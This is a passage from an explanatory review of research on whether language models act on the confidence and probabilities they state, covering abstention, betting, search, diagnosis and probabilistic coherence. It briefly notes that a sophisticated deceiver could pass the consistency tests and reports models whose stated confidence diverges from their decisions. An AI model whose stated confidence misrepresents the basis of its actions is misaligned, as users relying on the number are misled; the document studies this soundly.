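For the confidence classes, the part of verbal confidence that token probabilities could not explain predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. Kumaran also removed from token probabilities what verbal confidence could explain, and the remainder still predicted both correctness (AUROC 0.69) and abstention (0.63).

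Kumaran argues that if verbal confidence were only a noisy estimate of truth, the residual would be noise and would predict neither the model's decisions nor its correctness. This follows only if the noise doesn't affect the decisions. Suppose the evidence gives every answer a 70% chance of being right, but the model's ratings are 20 points too high or too low for reasons unrelated to truth. If the model commits only to answers it rates at 70% or above, it commits to those rated 90% and withholds those rated 50%. The residual then predicts every decision but not correctness, even though each rating is only a noisy estimate of the chance of being right.

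The two accounts that Kumaran compares have the same form. In both, verbal confidence is the sum of a truth signal and an independent component, and the model commits when that sum is high enough. The independent component is interpreted as noise in one account and as a tendency to commit in the other.

The residual analysis therefore answers only part of the objection. The residual doesn't predict correctness, which counts against the idea that verbal confidence predicts decisions so well because it contains evidence about correctness that token probabilities miss. But the analysis doesn't show whether the residual reflects a separate readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate of correctness that the model acts on. Either way, a user who reads the stated number as a probability is relying partly on something unrelated to correctness.

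Kumaran's other checks don't settle this question either. He replaced the decision prompt, which had warned the model to be careful, with a neutral one. GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the median gap for confidence classes was still 0.16. Controlling for question difficulty also made little difference.

### Reasoning models and steering

The gap also appears in models that write out their reasoning before answering. Kumaran tested Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3, Kimi K2 and GPT-oss-120B on four sets of questions. The models' confidence classes had a positive gap in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16. Token probabilities were available for seven combinations, and the gap for those probabilities was again close to zero.

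Token probabilities are a weaker standard of comparison here. By the time the model has finished reasoning, it has often settled on an answer and gives it nearly all the probability, even if it wavered earlier. Verbal confidence was better than token probabilities at ranking right answers above wrong ones in four of the seven combinations. After Kumaran removed the effects of correctness and token probabilities, verbal confidence kept a median of about 87% of its power to predict abstention. This is weaker evidence than the result for the other models, because controlling for token probabilities can't remove much information about correctness when they contain little of it.

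Kumaran also tested whether Gemma 4's internal activations predict its later decision about whether to abstain. He trained two probes on the activations just after the model answered, before it had seen the prompt about abstaining. The probe for the later decision reached an AUROC of 0.94, while the probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53, respectively. Much of the information that predicts the decision therefore appears once the model has an answer.

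Kumaran tested whether activations linked to verbal confidence could affect the decision to abstain by *steering* Gemma 4, or adding a chosen pattern to its activations as it ran. To get the pattern, he averaged the activations for the 100 answers with the highest verbal confidence and subtracted the average for the 100 with the lowest. He then removed the part that overlapped with a similar pattern for token probabilities. Steering towards low confidence while Gemma 4 was deciding made it abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. Steering with the part specific to token probabilities also changed how often it abstained.

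This shows that activity specific to verbal confidence can influence the decision. A model that estimated its chance of being right and then applied a threshold would respond the same way, so the experiment doesn't rule out the threshold account either.

### How a model arrives at the number

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might form an assessment while answering and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues tested these possibilities, mainly in Gemma 3, in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (March 2026). They gave the model a question, its own earlier answer and then a request to rate its confidence. They focused on the model's activations at the line break right after the answer. A model processes text from left to right, so these activations can't depend on the request that follows.

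Steering the activations at the line break raised or lowered the later rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the next token had no effect. Steering just before the model gave its rating worked best in layers 30 to 35, as one would expect if the model stores an assessment first and retrieves it later.

In another experiment, the researchers hid the answer by replacing its activations with averages, and the rating fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of the lost confidence. When they copied the activations at the line break from a question with a low rating to one with a high rating, the rating fell, although the text hadn't changed. Copying between two questions with similar ratings had a smaller effect, so the stored information concerns confidence and not just the answer's content.

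These results support the view that the model assesses its answer before anyone asks how confident it is, though the recovery was only partial and the model may also arrive at its stated confidence in other ways. The stored activations also explained much of the variation in verbal confidence that token probabilities did not explain. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, rather than just reporting how readily it produced the answer.

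A stated 80% can therefore reflect a real internal assessment without being an 80% chance of being right. Nothing in this mechanism makes the number match how often the model is right, and in Kumaran's later study, activations just after the answer predicted the model's decision much better than they predicted whether it was correct. Using the number as a probability requires knowing how often the same model has been right on similar questions when it said 80%. When ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra said 80% on open conjectures, it succeeded in three of eight cases.

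## Do models' yes-or-no decisions follow from the probabilities they state?

The strongest language models usually decide roughly as their stated probabilities imply, though their decisions can draw on information that those probabilities leave out. Weaker models are also more likely to say "yes" when they state a higher probability, but they often switch from "no" to "yes" at a threshold other than the one in their instructions. Both strong and weak models can give probabilities that contradict one another.

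### Dice, coins and unfinished sentences

In an early test, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) compared the probabilities models state with how they continue a text (*Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*). They asked open models multiple-choice questions, such as how likely a fair six-sided die is to land on 2. They also gave the models an unfinished text about the same die, ending "The die lands on face", and recorded the probability of each number as the next token.

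In multiple-choice questions about a die roll, the larger models almost always chose the right probability, one in six, but their completions favoured the number 1. When the text described a random choice between lettered options, the completions favoured A. Mentioning an earlier, irrelevant roll made the distortion worse. In models without instruction tuning, the largest error in any face's probability was 6 to 17 percentage points for a single roll, and 13 to 41 points when an earlier roll was mentioned. Completions were more accurate than multiple-choice answers when the text included partial information about the result. When told that the die had landed on an even number, the models gave odd numbers almost no probability in their completions, but many got the matching multiple-choice question wrong.

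These completions are weak evidence about decisions. A model that continues a text predicts what a writer would put next, and the numbers writers pick may be less evenly distributed than dice rolls. The completions also had no consequences. A better test would use decisions whose correctness depends on the probability.

### Two tests that work without known stakes

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. Each model could say yes, say no or defer. They didn't tell it how bad each error would be, so they had no threshold to check its decisions against. Instead, they tested two conditions that must hold if the stated probability is the belief behind the decision.

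One test, introduced in the first section, is that among patients given the same probability, the model's decision should not help predict who is ill. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of a disease, 30 of them have it, and the model diagnoses it in 40. About 12 of those 40 should have the disease, and about 18 of the other 60. If the actual numbers are 20 and 10, the model fails the test.

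Unusual values can't explain such a difference, because they would change how many of these patients the model diagnoses but not whether it picks the sick ones. A model choosing at random would diagnose sick and healthy patients at the same rate. Miscalibration can't explain it either, because even if half of the patients with a stated probability of 30% were ill, illness should be equally common among those the model diagnosed and those it didn't.

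Yamin and colleagues prove this for a broad class of decision-makers, who need not always choose the best action. Such a decision-maker sets the probability *q*(*a*) of each action *a* so as to make

Σ *q*(*a*) × *V*(*a*) − *C*(*q*)

as large as possible. *V*(*a*) is the expected value of the action given the decision-maker's belief, and *C* is a cost that can represent, for example, a reluctance to depart from a default policy. The evidence affects *V* only through the belief, so two patients with the same probability have the same chance of each decision. The same conclusion holds for common models of risk aversion.

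The proof assumes that the value of an action depends on the patient's condition and not on the evidence. Without this assumption, a critic could explain away any pattern by supposing, for instance, that the model assigns a higher value to making a diagnosis when the patient has jaundice.

A model that stated random probabilities and decided at random would pass this information test, so Yamin and colleagues also require decisions to move in the right direction as the stated probability rises. If the only options are yes and no, the share of "yes" decisions must not fall. The option to defer complicates this, because a higher probability might turn some "no" decisions into deferrals and some deferrals into "yes".

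The test gives "no", deferral and "yes" each a value between 0 and 1, with higher values for actions that gain more if the patient is ill. Suppose the values are 0, 0.5 and 1. A group of patients with 10% "yes", 20% deferrals and 70% "no" then averages 0.20, and a group with 20% "yes", 40% deferrals and 40% "no" averages 0.40. A model passes if its average never falls from one group to the next as the stated probability rises. The test uses whichever values fit the model's decisions best, so a model fails only if no values meet this condition.

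Yamin and colleagues prove that any record that passes both tests could have come from a decision-maker of this kind who held the stated beliefs. Passing doesn't show that the model holds those beliefs, and they note that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass too.

### Results on four diagnostic tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with both minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models had to diagnose structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants, with 200 cases per task. The heart and diabetes cases came from real data, and the others from probability models that a paediatrics expert had built.

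All 16 combinations of model and task failed the information test, and recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't change this. To measure the size of the failures, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's condition from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the decision together. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the mean squared error.

| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
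|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4% | 9.9% | 22.4% | 14.6% |
| Colic | 6.3% | 6.9% | −3.5% | 11.1% |
| Fever | −0.1% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% |
| Average | 6.2% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 15.2% |

Most of the failures were mild, since a 5% reduction would only take a squared error from 0.200 to 0.190. The 95% interval for the reduction was entirely above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations, but those eight included all four heart disease results. In those cases, a doctor who saw only the stated probability would miss useful information in the model's decision.

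Random variation in the stated probabilities may explain some of this. When Yamin and colleagues repeated a request, the answers had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Suppose a model's underlying estimate for a patient is 40%, but it states 30%. If its decision reflects the 40%, the decision adds information about the estimate. The stated number is then an incomplete report of that estimate, even though the model isn't systematically withholding anything.

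The models did better on the test of direction. In nine combinations, as the stated probability rose, the decisions clearly moved the right way throughout. In six others, the results were compatible with decisions that sometimes stayed the same but never moved the wrong way. The one failure was Llama 4 Scout on the fever task, and its average moved the wrong way by only about 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1.

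Llama was also the only model whose stated probabilities depended much on how the experimenters said they would score them. Its probabilities shifted by about 22 percentage points, compared with a random variation of about 10, even though telling a model that its error will be squared gives it no new evidence about the patient. The other models' shifts were no larger than their usual variation.

### One belief behind sixteen replies

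Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

Each model answered 16 separate prompts about every case. Three asked how likely the claim was, as a number, on a five-point verbal scale, or as a choice among five ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve presented four decision problems in three ways each:

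| Threshold for "yes" | Cost of a wrong "no" compared with a wrong "yes" | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 times as high | win 2 points or lose 1 |
| 20% | 4 times as high | win 4 points or lose 1 |
| 10% | 9 times as high | win 9 points or lose 1 |
| 5% | 19 times as high | win 19 points or lose 1 |

The threshold formula from the second section gives the same decision for all three versions in each row. "Yes" is better when *p* is above 1/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the relative cost or the number of points won.

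Smolin and Wilder then asked whether a single number per case could account for all the replies. They assume that the model has a hidden degree of belief *z* in each case and that its stated probabilities scatter around *z*. For each decision prompt, the probability *P* of a "yes" follows

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = α + β × log(*z*/(1 − *z*)),

where β is positive, so a higher belief always makes "yes" more likely. They estimate α and β for each prompt from one set of cases. For a new case, they infer *z* from some of the model's replies and use it to predict the rest.

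Predictable decisions would prove little on their own because, as Wilder points out in *do LLMs have beliefs*, any behaviour fits some strange enough combination of beliefs and preferences. The formula rules out most of these combinations because it allows only one belief per case and a simple rising curve for each decision.

For highly capable models, the inferred belief still predicted the other replies well. When a model's replies to two cases differed, the prediction ranked the cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. It explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the replies. Weaker models' replies were much harder to predict. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or more flexible curves, made almost no difference, so there was no sign that the replies depended on a second kind of belief.

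For the best models, one stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all the other replies. Smolin and Wilder measure predictive power by how far the ranking exceeds chance. For example, if the inferred belief ranked 90% of pairs correctly, which is 40 points above chance, the stated probability would have to rank more than 86% correctly.

Smolin and Wilder also repeated Yamin and colleagues' information test, using the inferred belief instead of a single stated number. For highly capable models, the remaining link between decisions and outcomes was small, averaging below 5% relative to how common the outcome was. This supports the idea that random variation in single reports causes some of the failures in the diagnostic tasks. The evidence is indirect because the models and tasks were different, and because Smolin and Wilder inferred each belief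 partly from the decision they were testing.

### Predictable decisions at the wrong threshold

A model's decisions can be easy to predict from the probabilities it states and still be wrong given those probabilities. Suppose a prompt tells a model to screen every patient with at least a 10% chance of kidney disease, but the model screens only those to whom it gives 25% or more. It would answer "no" for a patient at 15%, even though the prompt calls for a "yes". An observer who had seen the model's earlier decisions would predict this one correctly. The model would also pass both of Yamin and colleagues' tests, since neither test requires a particular threshold.

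Smolin and Wilder's formula covers such cases because α and β can take whatever values fit the data. With α = 2.2 and β = 2, for example, the chance that the model screens a patient is 10% when *z* is 10%, 50% when *z* is 25% and 90% when *z* is 50%. Whatever the prompt said, the effective threshold is 25%, where "yes" and "no" are equally likely.

Of the three models tested, GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, had effective thresholds closest to the instructed ones, and it made little difference whether the prompt gave a threshold, error costs or a bet. The effective thresholds of Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off and varied between versions of the same problem.

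Models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could justify this. Risk aversion could also explain some of the mismatches between bets and stated beliefs that Arka Pal and colleagues reported in 2025.

In a harder test, the observer has to predict decisions in a version of the problem that was not among the training examples. The formula then uses the instructed threshold τ:

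log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = α + β × [log(*z*/(1 − *z*)) − log(τ/(1 − τ))],

with the same α and β for every version. This works well only if a model responds to stated thresholds, costs and bets in the same way. The most capable models' decisions remained highly predictable, even when both the version and the domain were new. Predictions for weaker models became considerably less accurate.

Smolin and Wilder conclude that weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities. If such a model gives one patient a 15% chance of disease and another 30%, a user can expect it to be more willing to screen the second. But the user would have to see how the model has decided similar cases to know whether it will screen the first patient when instructed to use a 10% threshold.

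### When separate conversations reach different beliefs

Smolin and Wilder asked the models to reason before giving each reply, so a probability and a decision about the same case could rest on different reasoning. To see how much this mattered, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without asking for a number. They then used each piece as the starting point for five requests for a probability, which gave 750 probabilities per model and domain.

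About half of the variation in the probabilities the model gave for the same case came from differences in its reasoning. The rest arose because the model produced different numbers from the same reasoning.

In a second experiment, the researchers sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case from the models, without adding any text of their own, and followed each piece with all 16 prompts. They could usually predict a reply to some extent from replies that followed a different piece of reasoning about the same case. They could predict it better, sometimes much better, from other replies that followed the same piece. Some of the disagreement between separate conversations therefore comes from the model changing its belief rather than failing to act on it.

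Wilder asks whether a language model is better described as a platform that can simulate several agents, each with its own beliefs, or as one agent with beliefs beneath its different personas. The branching experiment supports a position between the two, at least for ordinary reasoning. Conversations with the same model tend towards similar beliefs, but a probability from the same conversation predicts a particular decision better than one from another conversation.

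### Coherence and Dutch books

Probabilities can be incoherent even if someone acts on them. Cleo, from the first section, gives rain a 70% chance and a dry day 50%. If she treats these numbers as fair prices, a bettor can charge her 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it stays dry. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book, and de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent.

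An early study of language models, Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, used combinations of probabilities that must add up to zero. One of these is

*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B* and not *A*) − *P*(*A* or *B*) = 0.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of LLaMA-2 all broke such rules on questions about weather and politics, though the larger models came closer to obeying them. The errors followed a pattern psychologists had already found in people. Combinations of probabilities with equal numbers of plus and minus signs averaged near zero, while those with more plus signs came out too high.

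A pull towards 50% would produce this pattern. Suppose the coherent probabilities are 40%, 20% and 60%, but each report moves a fifth of the way towards 50%, giving 42%, 26% and 58%. Adding the first two and subtracting the third then gives 10% instead of zero. If the combination added two probabilities and subtracted two, the distortions would cancel. Incoherent reports can therefore come from coherent underlying estimates, just as shifted decisions can come from an orderly belief.

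In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for a question and its negation failed a consistency check 43% of the time. Correcting the forecasts to remove this inconsistency reduced the failure rate to 33% after one round and 9% after four. The failure rate on reworded questions also fell, from 27% to 17%.

Checking one rule at a time can miss contradictions that involve several forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, instead calculated the largest profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee by combining bets on all of a model's forecasts. In Cleo's case, the bettor stakes a total of $2 on the two bets and makes 20 cents, or 0.10 per unit. To make her probabilities coherent, at least one of them must change by that same amount, 10 percentage points, or more. Changing them to 60%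 and 40% would be enough.

Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's. They divided the possible returns into a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise. These four ranges combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and the models gave a probability for each event in a separate conversation. In one set of replies, the probability was 40% for a small fall, 38.33% for a small rise and 81.67% for "a small fall or a small rise", although the first two add up to only 78.33%. A bettor who put a third of the total stake on each of the two separate events and a third against the combined one would be sure to gain 0.011 per unit staked.

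The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. For Mistral, making the 14 forecasts coherent would on average require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent ones were generally more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). Forecasts can be coherent and still inaccurate, as they would be if someone were certain that every stock would rise by 150% tomorrow.

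Andrews and Sarkar studied GPT-OSS-120B in more detail:

- Irrelevant remarks in the prompt increased its incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. The strongest effects came from a user's gut feeling that the probability was 70% and from a user's optimism, but a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% also had an effect.
- Questions that linked two stocks or several days produced more incoherence than the same number of less closely connected questions.
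- Averaging five replies helped only slightly, because 95% of the answers were the same all five times.
- Asking for all 14 probabilities at once removed nearly all the incoherence.

Random variation was therefore not the main problem for this model. It could produce coherent forecasts when it was given related questions together, but usually didn't when it was given them one at a time. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly reports that probabilities from different conversations often broke basic rules, while those of stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation. Coherence is easier within a conversation because a model that has already written "70%" for rain can subtract that from 100% to get 30% for a dry day.

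### Does coherence go with consistent decisions?

Cleo and Ana show that coherent probabilities and consistent decisions can each occur without the other. Yamin and colleagues tested whether models have both in practice. They asked models for the probability of a disease with one fact about the patient missing, and then for its probability given each possible value of that fact. The first probability should equal the average of the later ones, weighted by the probability the model gives each value, just as today's forecast should equal the weighted average of tomorrow's possible forecasts.

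The language models generally departed from this rule much more than a conventional statistical model did. None of them was the most coherent on every task, and those that had done well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well here. The comparison covers only four model settings and one kind of coherence, so it can't show how closely coherence and good decisions are related across models. It does mean that users can't assume a model's probabilities will add up just because its decisions are sensible.

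## Do models bet, abstain and look things up as their confidence implies?

When models are less confident, they are generally more likely to search for information, back down when challenged and decline to answer. But many place bets that contradict their own forecasts, and they often keep answering when the penalty for an error is far larger than the reward for a right answer. How often they abstain depends more on the wording of the prompt than on the stakes.

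### Betting at market odds

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small) in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. In the first experiment, each model had $100 to bet at a market's odds. Its goal was to maximise either its expected money or the expected logarithm of its money. The second goal calls for smaller bets.

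As a control, the models first bet on the toss of a fair coin, with the market putting the chance of heads at 25% or 75%. The best bet on the underpriced side is $100 for the first goal and about $33 for the second. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet the right amount every time, even though the prompt's sample calculation for the second goal was partly wrong, giving a bet of $13.30 instead of the formula's $40. Gemma chose the wrong side in two of its four bets, and the other models always chose the right one. Most of the models could therefore turn a known probability into a sensible bet.

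The main test used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. The researchers obtained each model's probability in one conversation, either as a stated number or from the token probabilities of "T" and "F". In another conversation, they presented the site's forecast as a market price and asked the model to bet.

A model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet against it if the market's odds imply 80%. A ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs 80 cents and is worth 60 cents by the model's estimate, while the opposite ticket costs 20 cents and is worth 40. Pal and colleagues call a bet consistent if it is on the same side as the best bet given the model's probability and the market's odds, so "no" is consistent here. They describe inconsistent models as betting "against the side in which they believe", which could wrongly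 suggest that a model should bet on whatever it thinks more likely than not.

No model chose the right side more than 79% of the time under either goal or either measure of confidence. Choosing at random would give 50%, and the GPT models often did worse than that. When the goal was to maximise the logarithm, most models' bets were on average further from the best bet than a bet of zero would have been.

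Seeing the price could rationally have changed the models' beliefs, because a forecast based on at least 100 people is evidence even if the market is inefficient, as the prompt said. A model at 60% might reasonably move to 70% on seeing a price of 80%. It should still bet against the event, but $12.50 instead of $25 if it is maximising the expected logarithm of its wealth. If it moved all the way to 80%, it would have no reason to prefer either side, and its choice would be arbitrary because the prompt required a bet. Learning from the price can therefore explain small bets and some arbitrary ones. It can't easily explain why a model would usually bet on the wrong side, because the model's probability would have to move past the price.

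Random variation can also produce mismatches. If the market is at 65% and a model's estimate is 60% in the first conversation but 68% in the second, the bet counts as inconsistent. However, each model's choices of side under the two goals correlated at about 0.9, so they were fairly stable. The betting prompt may have led the models to a different but stable estimate. Since the researchers compared the bets with probabilities from the other conversation, they couldn't distinguish a change in the estimate from a failure to act on the original one.

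A model's forecast influences its decision more when both are in the same conversation. In a simulated market in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), models stated the returns they expected and then traded. Their forecasts had some of the same biases as human investors' forecasts, but their trades followed their forecasts more closely than human investors' do.

### Searching and standing by an answer

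In the second experiment, the models could answer each of 400 trivia questions directly or use a search tool. The prompt described the tool as reliably correct and told the models to search only if they were unsure. Pal and colleagues divided the questions into ten groups by the model's confidence, which they had measured separately, and checked whether the model searched less often as confidence rose. This test doesn't assume that "unsure" means any particular probability. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the search rate falls from each group to the next more confident one and about 0 if there is no pattern.

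Most scores were positive but well below 1. Mistral's searches were almost unrelated to its stated confidence, and Llama's were almost unrelated to its token probabilities. A high score doesn't show that a model searched enough. A model could score 1 by searching on 10% of the questions in its least confident group and on slightly fewer in each more confident group, while nearly always guessing when unsure.

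In the third experiment, the researchers told a model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it kept the answer. The questions covered general facts, graduate-level science, school mathematics and the output of computer code. A consistent model should keep its answer more often when its confidence is higher. The table shows the average rank correlation for two measures of confidence. The researchers drew repeated samples only from the open models.

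| Model | Token probabilities | Repeated samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | – |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.59 |

The results depend heavily on how one measures confidence. On the factual questions, Llama scored −0.89 with token probabilities, so it was more likely to give up the answers it was surer of. With repeated samples, it scored 0.64. Pal and colleagues accept that it may be that none of their measures captures the belief a model acts on, if it has a single one. They conclude that researchers should judge such measures by both their calibration and how well they predict behaviour.

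Calibration was a poor guide to consistency. Across eight combinations of experiment and confidence measure, the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.17, compared with 0.51 between consistency and task performance. Individual correlations with calibration ranged from −0.46 to 0.69. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so these results don't rule out a relationship between calibration and consistency, but a user can't assume that a well-calibrated model will act on its probabilities.

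### Penalties that rarely make models abstain

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the exact penalty for a wrong answer. In their test, RiskEval, a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses λ points, with λ between 0.1 and 100. Under the threshold formula, a model should answer if its confidence is at least 9% when λ is 0.1, 91% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 100. Ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered or abstained and stated their confidence in the same reply.

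RiskEval has two main measures of agreement:

- *Policy consistency* is the share of questions on which the model's decision matches the formula applied to its own stated confidence.
- *Normalised regret* is the distance between the model's confidence and the threshold when the decision is wrong by that standard, and zero otherwise. If a model answers at 70% when the penalty is 10, its normalised regret is 0.91 − 0.70 = 0.21. Multiplying by 1 + λ gives the expected loss, about 2.3 points.

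Wang and colleagues found that models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, nor should it. Policy consistency was high for penalties up to 5, but at penalties of 10 or more it fell sharply on the harder tests, where the models' confidence was often below the threshold.

High policy consistency can reflect overconfidence. Like Ben in the first section, a model that says 99% every time and always answers is acting on its probabilities, even if those probabilities are bad. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest policy consistency, 62%, at penalties of 10 or more. Its average confidence was 85%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.73.

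### Applying the threshold from outside

Software can apply the threshold for the model by reading its stated confidence and withholding the answer if the number is too low. Wang and colleagues calculated how this would have changed the scores. The table shows results for two models, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

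| Test and model | ECE | Policy consistency | Score, model decides | Score, outside rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-nano | 0.48 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini | 0.58 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPQA Diamond, GPT-5-nano | 0.09 | 0.5% | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| GPQA Diamond, GPT-5-mini | 0.09 | 16% | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GSM8K, GPT-5-nano | 0.16 | 2% | 0.005 | 0.002 |
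| GSM8K, GPT-5-mini | 0.02 | 71% | 0.003 | 0.022 |

With the outside rule, GPT-5-nano's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose sharply, from −0.688 to −0.004. At a penalty of 10, that would mean losing 0.04 points per question instead of 7.6. But abstaining on every question would have scored 0, and all ten models scored below 0 on this test even with the rule. GPT-5-nano's average confidence was 51%, so the rule withheld nearly all its answers. The gain therefore doesn't show that the model could tell which of its answers were right.

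Wang and colleagues write that models often "know" their own uncertainty but fail to use it. The claim that they "know" it is doubtful on Humanity's Last Exam, where the ten models' expected calibration errors (ECEs) ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. GPT-4.1-mini had an average confidence of 91% and an ECE of 0.84, so if it was overconfident at every confidence level, it was right only about 7% of the time.

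GPQA Diamond provides better evidence for the claim. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence there was fairly well calibrated and almost always too low to justify answering, yet the model answered nearly every question. An outside rule can correct this failure to act on confidence, but it can't correct errors in the confidence itself. On GSM8K, the rule slightly lowered the same model's score because the model was underconfident, stating 81% on average when it was right about 97% of the time.

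Experiments with games also suggest that models sometimes fail to act on what they have worked out. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models failed to choose the action that was best according to their own estimates, including estimates they had stated. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about some failures of agents in simple grid worlds.

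### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They first measured confidence without allowing the models to abstain, using token probabilities calibrated on other questions. Then they asked the same questions with "abstain" as a fifth option.

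GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted which questions it abstained on much better than their difficulty or subject did. A 10-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at 77% confidence.

However, the switch was gradual. A model that answered only when its calibrated probability of being right was at least 77% would be right on at least 77% of the questions it answered. GPT-4o was right on 69% of the questions it chose to answer, compared with 64% when it had to answer all of them. Its verbal confidence also helped predict abstention, as it did in Kumaran's later commit-or-abstain study.

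To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 with a pattern that distinguished high-confidence from low-confidence questions. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with strong steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with strong steering towards high confidence.

This shows that the pattern affects abstention, but the pattern may represent more than confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the two sets of questions using the difference between Gemma's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining. Steering may therefore have directly changed Gemma's tendency to pick "abstain", apart from any change in its confidence. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift also includes the probability of abstaining.

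In a last experiment, they told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but didn't follow it closely. By the fitted rule, GPT-4o would be as likely to abstain as to answer at 80% confidence with a threshold of 46%, and at 60% confidence with a threshold of 10%. It was therefore far too cautious, while the models in RiskEval weren't cautious enough.

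### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ in almost everything that could affect abstention.

| | Wang and colleagues | Kumaran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Ten, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B |
| Wording | Asks for the model's "best answer"; mentions abstaining in the scoring rule | Lists abstaining as an option; the first prompt says "It's better to be safe than sorry" |
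| Stakes | A penalty from which the model must work out the threshold | No stated stakes at first, then a threshold in per cent |
| Confidence | The number the model states with its answer | Calibrated token probabilities and a separate verbal rating |
| Question | Does the decision match the right threshold? | Does lower confidence make abstaining more likely? |

The findings are compatible because they concern two different questions. A model's decisions can depend on its confidence and still follow the wrong threshold, as in the kidney screening example in the previous section.

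The results also depend on the choice of models and prompts. Kumaran and colleagues left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. Gemma hardly responded to the stated thresholds at first, so they tried 20 rewordings and used the one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Their results therefore describe how models abstain once a prompt has got them to do so. Wang and colleagues also tried a stronger prompt that told models to use their confidence and abstain if it was too low. This made almost no difference, but the prompt still asked for the model's best answer.

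### Later tests

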